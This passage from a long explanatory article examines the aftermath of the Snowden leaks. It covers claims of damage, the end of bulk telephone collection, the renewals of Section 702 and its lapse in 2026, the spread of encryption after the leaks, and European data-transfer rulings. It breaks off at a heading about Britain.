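Snowden has said since 2013 that he gave all his files to journalists in Hong Kong and took none to Russia. The House Intelligence Committee stated that he "has had, and continues to have" contact with Russian intelligence services, but officials blacked out the supporting evidence. Snowden denied the claim, though his memoir describes one encounter, in which a Russian intelligence officer approached him at the Moscow airport and asked for his help. Snowden says he refused.

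Some contact was almost inevitable for a former American intelligence employee who needed Russia's permission to stay, so it is not evidence that Snowden handed over files. The committee's public evidence that he did was the Russian parliamentarian's disputed remark. The committee also wrote that it was "not clear which of the documents Snowden removed" another party had, and officials blacked out that party's name.

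In June 2015, the *Sunday Times* made the boldest public claim, reporting that Russia and China had decrypted Snowden's files and that MI6 had withdrawn agents from hostile countries. It cited unnamed British officials. One told the paper that Snowden had blood on his hands, while another said there was no evidence that anyone had been harmed. Its reporter conceded in a television interview that the paper did not know how the two governments had obtained the files and was publishing what it believed to be the British government's position. No government has since released evidence for the story.

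Russia or China could also have stolen files from the journalists. In August 2013 British police detained David Miranda, Glenn Greenwald's partner, at Heathrow airport. British officials said he was carrying about 58,000 encrypted secret documents and a piece of paper with the password to one of the files. Foreign intelligence services had strong reasons to target everyone who held a copy. There is no public proof that any of them succeeded, but a competent service would have tried to hide the theft.

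### Secret evidence and revised judgements

Critics of the damage claims object that the agencies whose programmes Snowden exposed are judging the harm and hiding their evidence. Officials answer that adversaries could learn from a list of lost sources which of their countermeasures had worked. That is a good reason to hide details of current operations, but a much less convincing one for a programme that ended years ago. Clapper's Afghan example shows that officials can describe such a loss when they choose to.

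Officials also argue that the worst harm may never become public, because the public wouldn't learn of a source who stopped answering messages or died in a foreign prison. Critics reply that nobody could disprove this claim. Secrecy makes it reasonable to think that the damage exceeds what the public can see, but it gives no basis for estimating by how much.

Some officials later softened their judgements, but in June 2014 Clapper still called the damage profound, even as the agencies lowered their estimate of what Snowden had taken. The same month Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's new director, told the *New York Times* that some terrorist groups had changed how they communicated, but that he did not consider the leaks catastrophic. Eric Holder, who was Attorney General when prosecutors charged Snowden, said in 2016 that Snowden had performed a "public service" by starting a debate. He also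 said that the leaks had harmed American interests and put agents at risk, and that Snowden should still be punished.

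## What did governments change, and did the surveillance continue?

The debate that Holder credited to Snowden ended one of the NSA's two best-known programmes, the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, in November 2015. Surveillance under Section 702, the legal basis of the other programme, PRISM, grew from an estimated 89,138 foreign targets in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the collection continues under a court certification that runs until March 2027.

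### Two reviews of the telephone programme

In August 2013 President Obama asked five outside experts to review the NSA's surveillance. They included Michael Morell, who had just retired as deputy director of the CIA, and Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser. In December the group reported that the bulk telephone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could readily have obtained the useful ones in time with ordinary orders for particular records. It recommended that the phone companies or another private body hold the records.

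After the leak, officials said that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist "events", counting the telephone programme and Section 702 together. PCLOB, the independent oversight board, reviewed cases the government presented as successes. It found no threat to the United States in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, the taxi driver Basaaly Moalin, who had not planned an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

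Three of the board's five members concluded in January 2014 that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that it should end. The other two, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the government's legal reading was reasonable. They also objected to judging the programme by the plots it had stopped, because a search that finds no American contacts can tell investigators where not to look. That benefit is real, but modest for a database covering most of the country. In March 2015 the Associated Press reported that the NSA had considered abandoning the programme in the months before the leak, because some officials thought it cost more than it was worth.

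### The end of bulk collection and of its replacement

Obama made the first changes himself in January 2014. He limited searches to two hops from the seed number instead of three and arranged for the FISA Court to approve each seed in advance, except in emergencies.

Congress took longer to act. A reform bill failed in the Senate in November 2014, two votes short of the 60 it needed to proceed. But Section 215 was about to expire, and members who wanted to keep its ordinary uses needed a new law. Six days after the Second Circuit's ruling in May 2015, the House passed the USA FREEDOM Act 338 to 88. The Senate passed it 67 to 32 on 2 June, and Obama signed it the same day.

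The USA FREEDOM Act left call records with the phone companies. To get them, the government needed a FISA Court order for a specific number that it reasonably suspected was linked to international terrorism. The companies then supplied the call records for that number and for the numbers it had been in contact with. The act also banned bulk orders for other kinds of records under Section 215.

Even with collection limited to two hops, the NSA received more than 434 million records in 2018, counting duplicates, from orders aimed at only 11 targets. That June the agency announced that it was deleting all the records it had collected under the new system since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. ODNI reports that the NSA suspended the system in August 2019, deleted what it had collected, and lost the legal authority to run it in March 2020. PCLOB found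 that the system had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

The rest of Section 215 largely expired at the same time, because Congress could not agree on a renewal. The FBI went back to the narrow 1998 version of the law for new investigations, which covers transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. The FBI can still use the broader version for investigations or offences that began before 15 March 2020. The FISA Court issued three orders for business records in 2025, and ODNI identified none under the 1998 rules.

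### Outside lawyers and protections for foreigners

The USA FREEDOM Act also addressed the FISA Court's practice of hearing only from the government. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint an outside adviser, called an amicus curiae, unless it finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. The adviser may argue for privacy or explain the technology. This is weaker than giving the public an advocate in every case, because the judges can decide not to appoint an adviser. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for surveillance reform, told Congress that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases.

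The court sometimes refuses the government. In February 2025 it rejected a proposal to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, because the procedures at the NSA and the CIA did not set a high enough standard for using information about Americans. The government revised them, and the court approved the plan in April. Judge Bates's dispute with the NSA in 2011 had followed much the same course.

Obama set out new rules for foreigners' data in Presidential Policy Directive 28, issued on 17 January 2014. It limited agencies' use of information collected in bulk to six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. It also required agencies to give foreigners' personal information protections comparable to those for Americans. The directive did not ban bulk collection abroad, so it left programmes like MUSCULAR legally possible.

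President Biden replaced most of the directive in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, mainly to settle a dispute with Europe over data transfers. The order added a way for people in approved countries to request a review of how American agencies handled their data. In September 2025 PCLOB found that the agencies had updated their policies to comply, though the finding concerned written policies more than daily practice. The board had only one member by then, because President Trump had dismissed its three Democrats that January.

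### How Congress renewed Section 702

PCLOB judged Section 702 much more favourably than the telephone programme. In July 2014 it found the core of the Section 702 programme lawful and valuable, although it had doubts about some upstream collection and about searches for Americans. As one example of the programme's value, it cited the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda member's email address in Pakistan when Zazi, then an unknown man in Colorado, wrote to it for advice on making explosives.

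In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. It had told the FISA Court that analysts were breaking the rules on searching upstream data for information about Americans, and ending this kind of collection helped it win the court's approval to continue the rest of the programme for another year.

Congress renewed Section 702 for six years in January 2018. The renewal required each agency to have court-approved rules for searches and to record every search term associated with an American. It also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases, but the category was so narrow that by 2023 the bureau had never sought an order.

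The searches became the main controversy. A FISA Court opinion published in May 2023 described improper FBI searches for people arrested at protests over the killing of George Floyd, people suspected of taking part in the January 6 Capitol riot, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. That September, three of PCLOB's five members recommended that agencies get court approval before reading the results of searches for Americans.

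On 12 April 2024, the House voted on an amendment to require a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies, for people who consented and for some cybersecurity searches. It failed on a tie, 212 to 212. Republicans favoured it by 128 to 86, and Democrats opposed it by 126 to 84.

Officials who oppose a warrant argue that a search collects nothing new and that agents often need to search before they have enough evidence to persuade a judge. ODNI gives the example of a woman whose name and travel suggest she is a known terrorist. A quick search may show that she is someone else and spare her further investigation. Supporters of a warrant reply that the government would need one to read her messages if it had set out to collect them, and that writing to someone abroad does not remove this protection.

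The law that Congress passed that month tightened the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data but widened the surveillance. Agents must now opt in to include that data in a search, justify in writing each search for information about an American, and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer beforehand. The law also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. But it added drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies could gather foreign intelligence.

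The most disputed change concerned which companies must help with surveillance. The old definition covered phone and internet companies and similar services. The new one adds any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Critics said this could include a building's landlord or cleaning contractor. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, defends the change as a response to a FISA Court ruling that had excluded important newer intermediaries. This defense explains why Congress acted, but not why the new wording covers so much more than those intermediaries.

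### Are there really fewer searches for Americans?

FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI statistics cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published by the anoni.net community. The transparency report gives the same 2025 figure, along with 57,094 for 2023 and 5,518 for 2024. The FBI counts each year from December to November.

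These figures count each search term, such as a name or a phone number, once, however many times agents used it. One American may account for several terms. The FBI also counts every term in a batch as American if any one of them is, which raises the total. About 3,900 of the terms in 2025 concerned Americans whom the FBI was already investigating, and it used nearly 800 mainly to protect the person concerned. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported another 7,724 terms.

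A filtering tool makes the low totals harder to trust. An agent could search for a foreign suspect's email address, then use a drop-down menu to show only the messages exchanged with a particular American. The result was much the same as searching for the American directly. The Brennan Center says Justice Department reviewers learned of the tool in August 2024 and found that the FBI had not been counting these searches or following the new rules for them. The Volokh Conspiracy says the FBI did not at first consider filtering results to be a separate search, but now records and restricts use of the tool as if it were one.

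The missing searches make the 2024 figure particularly doubtful. *A Response to the Brennan Center's "Myths and Facts"* (Croner, 2026), a former NSA lawyer's defence of the programme, says the Brennan Center treats 2023 as the last year for which the data may be complete. But the total had already halved between 2022 and 2023, before Congress changed the law, which suggests that the FBI's own stricter rules had considerably reduced the searches.

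### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law kept Section 702 in force only until April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025) reported that Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, was already calling for a warrant requirement. Trump had once urged Congress to "KILL FISA", but his administration now wanted Section 702 renewed without changes.

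Republican leaders in the House tried to pass a five-year extension and then one of 18 months, but members of their own party helped defeat both. On 17 April the House instead passed an extension to 30 April, which Trump signed, according to My Privacy Blog (2026). Hours before it expired, Congress passed a second short extension, to 12 June. McDaniel (2026) gives the House vote as 261 to 111.

Support for renewing Section 702 fell after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence. Many Democrats who had accepted the surveillance did not want to renew it under him. Seven Republican senators voted against renewal on 5 June. On 11 June, 19 House Republicans voted against an extension, according to *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying* (Silverio, 2026). The House left for a scheduled recess without renewing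 Section 702, which expired the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called this probably the first meaningful lapse since Congress created the programme. In 2024 the Senate had missed its midnight deadline only briefly.

Accounts differ on why Section 702 expired. EFF, which had called for either a warrant requirement or expiry, credited Pulte. Masnick (2026), in *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires*, blamed Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill that he could not get through Congress. Both may have contributed, but Pulte's appointment better explains why the Democrats changed their minds. Republican rebels had already defeated the longer renewals in April, so the leadership needed Democratic votes, which the appointment made harder to get.

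### Why the collection did not stop

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law provided for the automatic repeal of Section 702 and the provisions around it, rather than just an end to the government's permission. But a transition clause keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until it expires. The FISA Court had approved a certification for another year on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027.

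American companies still have to comply with the directives they have received. The clause preserves their protection from lawsuits, and the FISA Court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. A company could challenge the arrangement, but precedent is against such a challenge. In 2008, after the temporary law that preceded Section 702 had expired, the court still enforced a directive issued under it.

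Once the certification ends, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, unless Congress acts. It will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. ODNI counted 606 targets in 2025 under orders that required this proof, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702. Many of the Section 702 targets would not qualify, because Section 702 requires only that a foreigner abroad be likely to have useful intelligence. The agencies could still intercept communications outside the United States under presidential authority. In June, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

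The repeal also removed two sections that required the government to get a court order, based on probable cause, before targeting an American abroad. Letting the whole law expire would therefore reduce some protections for Americans as well as end the collection that reformers object to.

### A secret ruling and the defence bill

The FISA Court's March opinion approved another year of surveillance. The court also barred the FBI, the CIA and the NSA from using filters to pick out the messages of particular people who had been in contact with foreigners, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Daily Caller News Foundation. According to *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab.io summary of WIRED reporting, the court objected that the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. A Senate speech in the Congressional Record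 (2026) cited press reports that the administration was appealing.

Senator Ron Wyden, who had read the opinion, allowed the second extension to go ahead in return for help with publishing it. His office's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* says the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to seek the opinion's declassification. They asked for release by 15 May, but the administration refused. In a letter to colleagues on 3 June, Wyden (2026) said the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights and directed them to a classified summary.

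Delay was not unusual at that stage, because officials need time to remove secrets from an opinion, but the 2024 law gives them 180 days to review significant rulings for release. The court's March 2025 opinion came out on 12 September, two days before the deadline. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline for the 2026 opinion passed on 13 September. In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff called the secrecy illegal and demanded an explanation by 6 November. The opinion was still unpublished in early December. Most members of Congress can now read about the dispute and have access to classified material, which is an improvement on 2011. But voters again cannot see how a court has interpreted a surveillance law that Congress is debating.

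The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and supporters of the programme wanted to act before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Republican Senator Mike Rounds planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted a renewal before January because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner agreed with Himes on the timing, and that Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to winning them.

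Congress had already used the defence bill to extend Section 702 for four months in December 2023. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter opposing a repeat, signed by the group and 26 others. The signatories wanted an open debate and a vote on a warrant requirement. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress on the other side, warning that delay endangered lives at home and American troops abroad. On 18 November negotiators had not decided whether the new bill would include Section 702, and the anoni.net summary of 4 December reported no later decision.

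### Why one programme ended and the other did not

Section 702 has much better evidence of its usefulness than the telephone programme. Two reviews with access to secret files found almost no benefit from the telephone programme, while PCLOB found cases, such as Zazi's, in which Section 702 had led investigators to an unknown plotter. The government also says that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, relies on Section 702. That figure is hard to assess from outside, because an item may rely on an intercepted message for its main finding or for a minor detail. Masnick goes too far in saying that officials never present real evidence that Section 702 is necessary. But most of their evidence concerns surveillance of foreigners, and much less of it bears on whether the FBI needs to search the data for Americans without a warrant.

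Congress openly authorised a replacement system for collecting telephone records, without the bulk collection that people had objected to most. The NSA still shut it down because it produced little intelligence and the phone companies kept sending the wrong records.

Whose data the programmes collected also mattered. Every member of Congress had constituents in the telephone database, whereas the targets of Section 702 are foreigners, who cannot vote. The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages it collects incidentally, which makes it harder for opponents to show voters how much the surveillance affects them.

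The disclosures did the most legal damage to the telephone programme, because they made the Second Circuit's ruling possible. Section 702 had a firmer basis, since Congress had openly voted for it, and appeals courts have upheld the collection. Searching the collected data for Americans' messages is more open to legal challenge. In December 2024 a federal judge ruled that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching Section 702 data for the messages of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man convicted of supporting terrorism. She let the evidence stand because agents had acted in good faith. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explained the case to Congress as it debated renewal. Defendants still have few chances to win such rulings. From 2023 to 2025 prosecutors notified no defendants that they planned to use evidence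 from Section 702.

Large majorities of both parties in the House supported ending bulk telephone collection, so party politics does not explain that change well. It explains the lapse of 2026 much better. Between April and June, the law did not change and the surveillance did not become less useful, but Democrats came to trust the people in charge of it less. Snowden's documents had given reformers many of their arguments thirteen years earlier, but they still needed an expiry date and a quarrel over an appointment to stop a renewal. The collection continued even after the lapse.

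## How did technology companies, the public and other countries respond?

The largest technology companies could act without Congress, and between 2013 and 2016 they encrypted far more of their users' data. Encryption made the data harder to collect from cables but gave much less protection against legal demands for data the companies could still read. European courts twice struck down the rules for sending personal data to the United States. Several governments that had protested about the NSA also gave their own agencies firmer legal powers to conduct similar surveillance.

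### Links between data centres

MUSCULAR worked because Google and Yahoo had not encrypted the links between their data centres. Once a company encrypts such a link, anyone tapping the cable gets only scrambled data.

The leaks sped up Google's project to encrypt traffic between its data centres, but did not start it. HeraldNet's *Google tries to thwart Internet spying*, a *Washington Post* report from September 2013, says the company approved the work in 2012 and accelerated it in June 2013, after the PRISM stories. The *Post* did not reveal MUSCULAR until the end of October. Shortly afterwards, Google's security engineers announced with some anger that the traffic was now encrypted, according to Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA*.

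The disclosures seem to have mattered more at Microsoft. In *Protecting customer data from government snooping*, Smith (2013) promised that by the end of 2014 the company would encrypt customers' content moving between data centres, though he said it had no direct evidence that a government had broken in. Some of this was already in place. The plan also included perfect forward secrecy, which uses a fresh key for each session, so a spy who records traffic and later steals the company's main key still cannot read the recording.

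The companies hold the encryption keys to their links, so they can still decrypt a user's messages when a court order or a Section 702 directive requires it. An agency can also hack the user's computer. Christopher Soghoian of the ACLU told the *Post* that the NSA would get into any system it really wanted to. He said the point of the encryption was "making dragnet surveillance impossible".

### The spread of HTTPS

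HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, stops anyone on the network between the browser and the website from reading or altering a page. According to EFF, 27 percent of pages loaded in Firefox used it in 2013, and 78 percent did about ten years later. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reported that the share in Google's Chrome rose from between 30 and 45 percent in 2015 to between 95 and 99 percent around 2020.

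These percentages depend on what the browser counts. Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, imagine two people who each search Google over HTTPS and read the same nine unencrypted results. Encrypted pages make up 10 percent of page loads for the person who opens every result in a new tab, but 50 percent for the one who returns to the Google page before each new result. Still, both browsers recorded a very large rise, which the counting method is unlikely to explain.

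The main obstacle to encrypting websites had been certificates, the digital documents a website needs to prove its identity, which cost money and were awkward to install. Let's Encrypt, a service that provides free certificates and automates their installation, issued its first in September 2015 and its billionth in 2020, according to the Internet Security Research Group (2025), the nonprofit that runs it. Google also began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox started warning people before they typed a password into an unencrypted page.

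Snowden deserves only part of the credit for the spread of web encryption. Google had turned on encryption for Gmail in 2010, and the founders of Let's Encrypt had begun planning it in 2012. A survey cited by Felt and colleagues found that the number of leading websites with certificates grew by 23 percent between 2012 and 2013. The leaks gave website owners a reason to care about encryption, which engineers had wanted for years, and free certificates lowered the cost of adopting it.

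HTTPS greatly limits what programmes like Tempora and the NSA's upstream collection can read from traffic as it passes. But an observer on the cable can usually still see the website's name and how much data moved. An analyst using XKeyscore could therefore still have listed everyone who had visited a particular site, but not which pages they had read.

### Mass surveillance as a technical attack

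The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed the leaks at its meetings in July and November 2013. The following May it published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), usually known as RFC 7258. The document defines pervasive monitoring as widespread and often covert surveillance that gathers content or metadata indiscriminately. It calls this an attack in the technical sense that it defeats the intentions of the people communicating, without their agreement.

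Under this definition, the eavesdropper's motive is irrelevant. Farrell and Tschofenig argue that an intelligence agency and a criminal gang tapping a cable do the same thing to the traffic, so a protocol cannot block one and allow the other. Anyone designing a new standard must be able to explain, if asked, how they took mass monitoring into account. The aim is to make monitoring more expensive or easier to detect, since no protocol can rule it out. The IETF cannot make companies use its standards.

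The short text provoked more than 1,000 emails, and some participants objected to putting such a statement into the IETF's rules. Later work followed the text's position. Engineers designed a version of TLS, the encryption underneath HTTPS, that hides more of the opening exchange between browser and website, and found ways to encrypt the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. Most email travelled between mail servers unencrypted in 2013, but by 2023 more than 90 percent was encrypted.

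Those figures come from *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations*, by Farrell, Badii and colleagues, a set of four essays that differ on how much credit the leaks deserve. Stephen Farrell, who helped lead the IETF's security work, traces several protocols fairly directly to Snowden. Farzaneh Badii, a human rights researcher, thinks the leaks mostly sped up changes that engineers had hesitated over. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, points out that the standards had long existed but few people had been using them. Farrell also complains that engineers were much less annoyed by the tracking their own employers do for advertisers, which he thinks fits the definition of an attack just as well.

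### Withdrawing the weakened generator

Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA's weakened random number generator, is the clearest case of the leaks changing something by themselves. Most cryptographers wrongly assumed that nobody had used it since the 2007 warning about a possible back door. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) recounts that in 2013 the generator turned up in dozens of commercial software libraries and was the default in one sold by RSA Security. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

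NIST, the standards agency, had early reasons to doubt the generator. In October 2004 one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, asked a colleague in industry where the point *Q* came from. The colleague replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that *Q* could have been generated more openly, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. After the 2007 warning, NIST kept the generator because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers.

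After the September 2013 news stories, NIST immediately advised people to stop using the generator. NIST (2014) removed it from the draft of its revised guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and the agency made the removal final in 2015. The mathematics had not changed since 2007, so the leak almost certainly caused the reversal. Switching generators removed this weakness from products but could not protect traffic that a spy had already recorded.

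### Phones and messages

In September 2014 Apple changed the encryption on iPhones so that the company could no longer unlock most of them for the police, even with a warrant. Timberg's *Apple will no longer unlock iPhones for police* described the change as part of an effort by technology companies to answer claims that they had helped governments too readily. Google said it would also encrypt new Android phones by default, though slower phones delayed this.

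Phone encryption protects a device that someone has seized, so it affects the police far more than the NSA. It does not protect copies kept elsewhere. KUER (2014) noted that Apple could still hand over the photos, videos and emails that people had backed up to iCloud.

End-to-end encryption goes further, because only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys, so the company relaying the messages cannot read them. WhatsApp finished adding it for its more than one billion users in April 2016, according to *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016). Once the app detects that a contact's phone supports encryption, it stops sending that contact unencrypted messages, which prevents an attacker from switching it to a weaker mode. Encrypting texts between iPhones and Android phones took another decade. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change that May in *Victory!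 End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*.

End-to-end encryption limits PRISM more than any of these other changes, because a company served with a directive has no readable messages to hand over. The company may still know who wrote to whom and when. Agencies can still read messages by hacking a phone or obtaining a backup the user has not encrypted.

Apple had brought end-to-end encryption to the mass market with iMessage in 2011, before the leaks, but the leaks made privacy easier to sell. James Clapper claimed that Snowden brought commercial encryption forward by seven years. That figure is much too precise for the evidence, because some encryption projects had begun before the leaks and others depended on cheaper certificates and faster phones.

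None of these steps would have protected Americans from the bulk collection of telephone records, because a phone company has to know which numbers are calling each other in order to connect and bill the calls.

### Did American cloud companies lose business?

In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that the leaks would cost American cloud-computing companies between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. It assumed that they would lose 10 or 20 percent of the foreign market to competitors, but the evidence for this was thin. In a survey by an industry group that summer, a tenth of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the loss could reach $180 billion if American customers also took their business elsewhere.

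American cloud companies instead grew quickly. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016. The market research firm Synergy found that in Europe, where distrust of the NSA was strong, local providers' share of the cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent in 2022.

This does not quite refute the forecast of lost sales, because nobody can observe what American companies would have sold without Snowden's disclosures. But the forecast depended on customers moving to foreign providers in large numbers, and they did not. Customers who said they were worried had few alternatives that matched the American services on price and range.

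Some individual losses are easier to identify. In 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with Verizon, citing the NSA affair. In December 2013 Brazil chose the Swedish company Saab over Boeing for a $4.5 billion fighter jet order, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the spying had ruined Boeing's chances. Saab's aircraft was also cheaper, so Brazil might have chosen it anyway.

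### Did people read and search differently?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear someone is watching. Two studies looked for this effect by using the leaks as a natural experiment.

In a 2016 paper, the legal scholar Jon Penney examined monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He chose the articles using a list of words that the Department of Homeland Security looked for on social media. Over the 32 months he studied, views had been trending upward before June 2013, but they then dropped suddenly by between 20 and 30 percent, depending on the method, and trended downward afterward. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop.

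Alex Marthews, a privacy campaigner, and Catherine Tucker, an economist, studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get the searcher into trouble with the American government or embarrass them in front of friends. After the leaks, searches for terms rated as risky fell by roughly 5 percent relative to the others. In the United States the drop was mainly in terms that might interest the government, while elsewhere it also included personally sensitive ones.

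The Google estimate is probably the better guide to the size of the effect, because it draws on many more terms and countries. Penney's larger figure comes from a few dozen articles whose readership also rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would exaggerate the later fall in both studies. Penney's data also left out the growing number of visits from mobile phones, though that should have affected his comparison articles too. Neither study followed individuals, so they cannot show whether people who stopped searching had lost interest, were afraid to search or had moved to another search engine.

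The Pew Research Center reported in 2015 that 30 percent of American adults had taken at least one step to hide their information from the government. Most of them had done something modest, such as changing their privacy settings.

The disclosure changed people's behaviour in June 2013, because they could not avoid surveillance they had never heard of. The better reading of this change is that people had been searching freely only because they did not know the facts, and that they were entitled to decide for themselves once they did. A critic of Snowden could instead count the change as a harm caused by the leak.

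### Europe's courts and the transfer of data

European law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it will remain adequately protected. From 2000, American companies could meet this requirement by signing up to the Safe Harbour principles. Shortly after the first Snowden stories, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data regulator that Facebook's European arm was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it.

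The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in his favour on 6 October 2015 and struck down the Safe Harbour decision, on which more than 4,000 companies relied. It held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. The court faulted the European Commission for approving data transfers without establishing that American law offered adequate protection. It did not investigate how PRISM worked.

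The Commission negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, and Schrems challenged that too. The court struck it down on 16 July 2020. It found that Section 702 and the presidential order behind the NSA's foreign collection did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not complain to an independent tribunal. Companies could still use standard contracts to protect the data, but they had to check whether those contracts worked in practice. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers that relied on standard contracts.

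President Biden's order of October 2022 limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and led to a Data Protection Review Court within the Justice Department to hear foreigners' complaints. The Commission approved the new arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing that the review court was not independent and that agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court rejected the case on 3 September 2025. It found that the review court's judges had enough protection from dismissal and that reviewing bulk collection afterwards was sufficient. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the next month.

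The General Court judged the framework on the facts as they stood in July 2023, so it did not consider President Trump's dismissal of PCLOB's Democratic members in January 2025. The Commission had relied on the board to review how agencies applied the new rules. An appeal on points of law is also a poor way to raise such later events. They matter more to the Commission, which must monitor the United States and can suspend the framework, and to anyone who brings a new case.

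The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026 does not cancel the protections for Europeans, because those come from Biden's order and also cover surveillance under other powers. But any president can revoke or amend that order. If the current certification ends in 2027 without a new law, the NSA will find it harder to demand Europeans' messages from American companies, the practice Schrems originally complained about. The framework's text has not changed, but its oversight is weaker than when the Commission approved it.

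Schrems's complaint is strongly linked to Snowden because it was based on the PRISM stories, although European regulators already had doubts about Safe Harbour before 2013.

### Brazil, Germany and the United Nations

Snowden's files showed that the NSA had monitored the communications of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and the state oil company, Petrobras. In September 2013 Rousseff postponed a state visit to Washington and denounced the surveillance at the United Nations. She also pushed Congress to pass the Marco Civil, a bill on internet users' rights introduced in 2011, and signed it in April 2014. Her government had wanted to make foreign companies store Brazilians' data in Brazil, but dropped the idea to get the bill through. The final law limits access to private messages without a court order, but it also requires internet providers to keep records of their customers' connections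 for a year.

Brazil and Germany sponsored a UN resolution, *The right to privacy in the digital age*, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 18 December 2013. The United States and its closest intelligence partners had worked to soften an earlier draft that treated mass surveillance abroad as a potential human rights violation. The resolution was not binding, but it led to the appointment of a UN expert on privacy in 2015.

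Germany's parliament opened an inquiry in March 2014 that lasted three years. The government refused to bring Snowden to Berlin to testify, and the country's highest court let it withhold the list of targets that the NSA had given Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. The inquiry still embarrassed the BND more than the NSA. It emerged that the BND had searched its own intercepts on the NSA's behalf, using search terms some of which targeted European officials and companies. It had also spied on friendly governments on its own account, a practice Chancellor Angela Merkel had called unacceptable in 2013.

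In October 2016, before the inquiry had finished, parliament passed a law that explicitly allowed the BND to intercept foreigners' communications in bulk at exchanges inside Germany. The Constitutional Court struck down much of it in May 2020, ruling that the German constitution also protects the privacy of foreigners abroad. Parliament then rewrote the safeguards but kept the bulk interception power. Foreigners abroad still have no comparable right under the US Constitution.

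### Britain puts bulk surveillance into law

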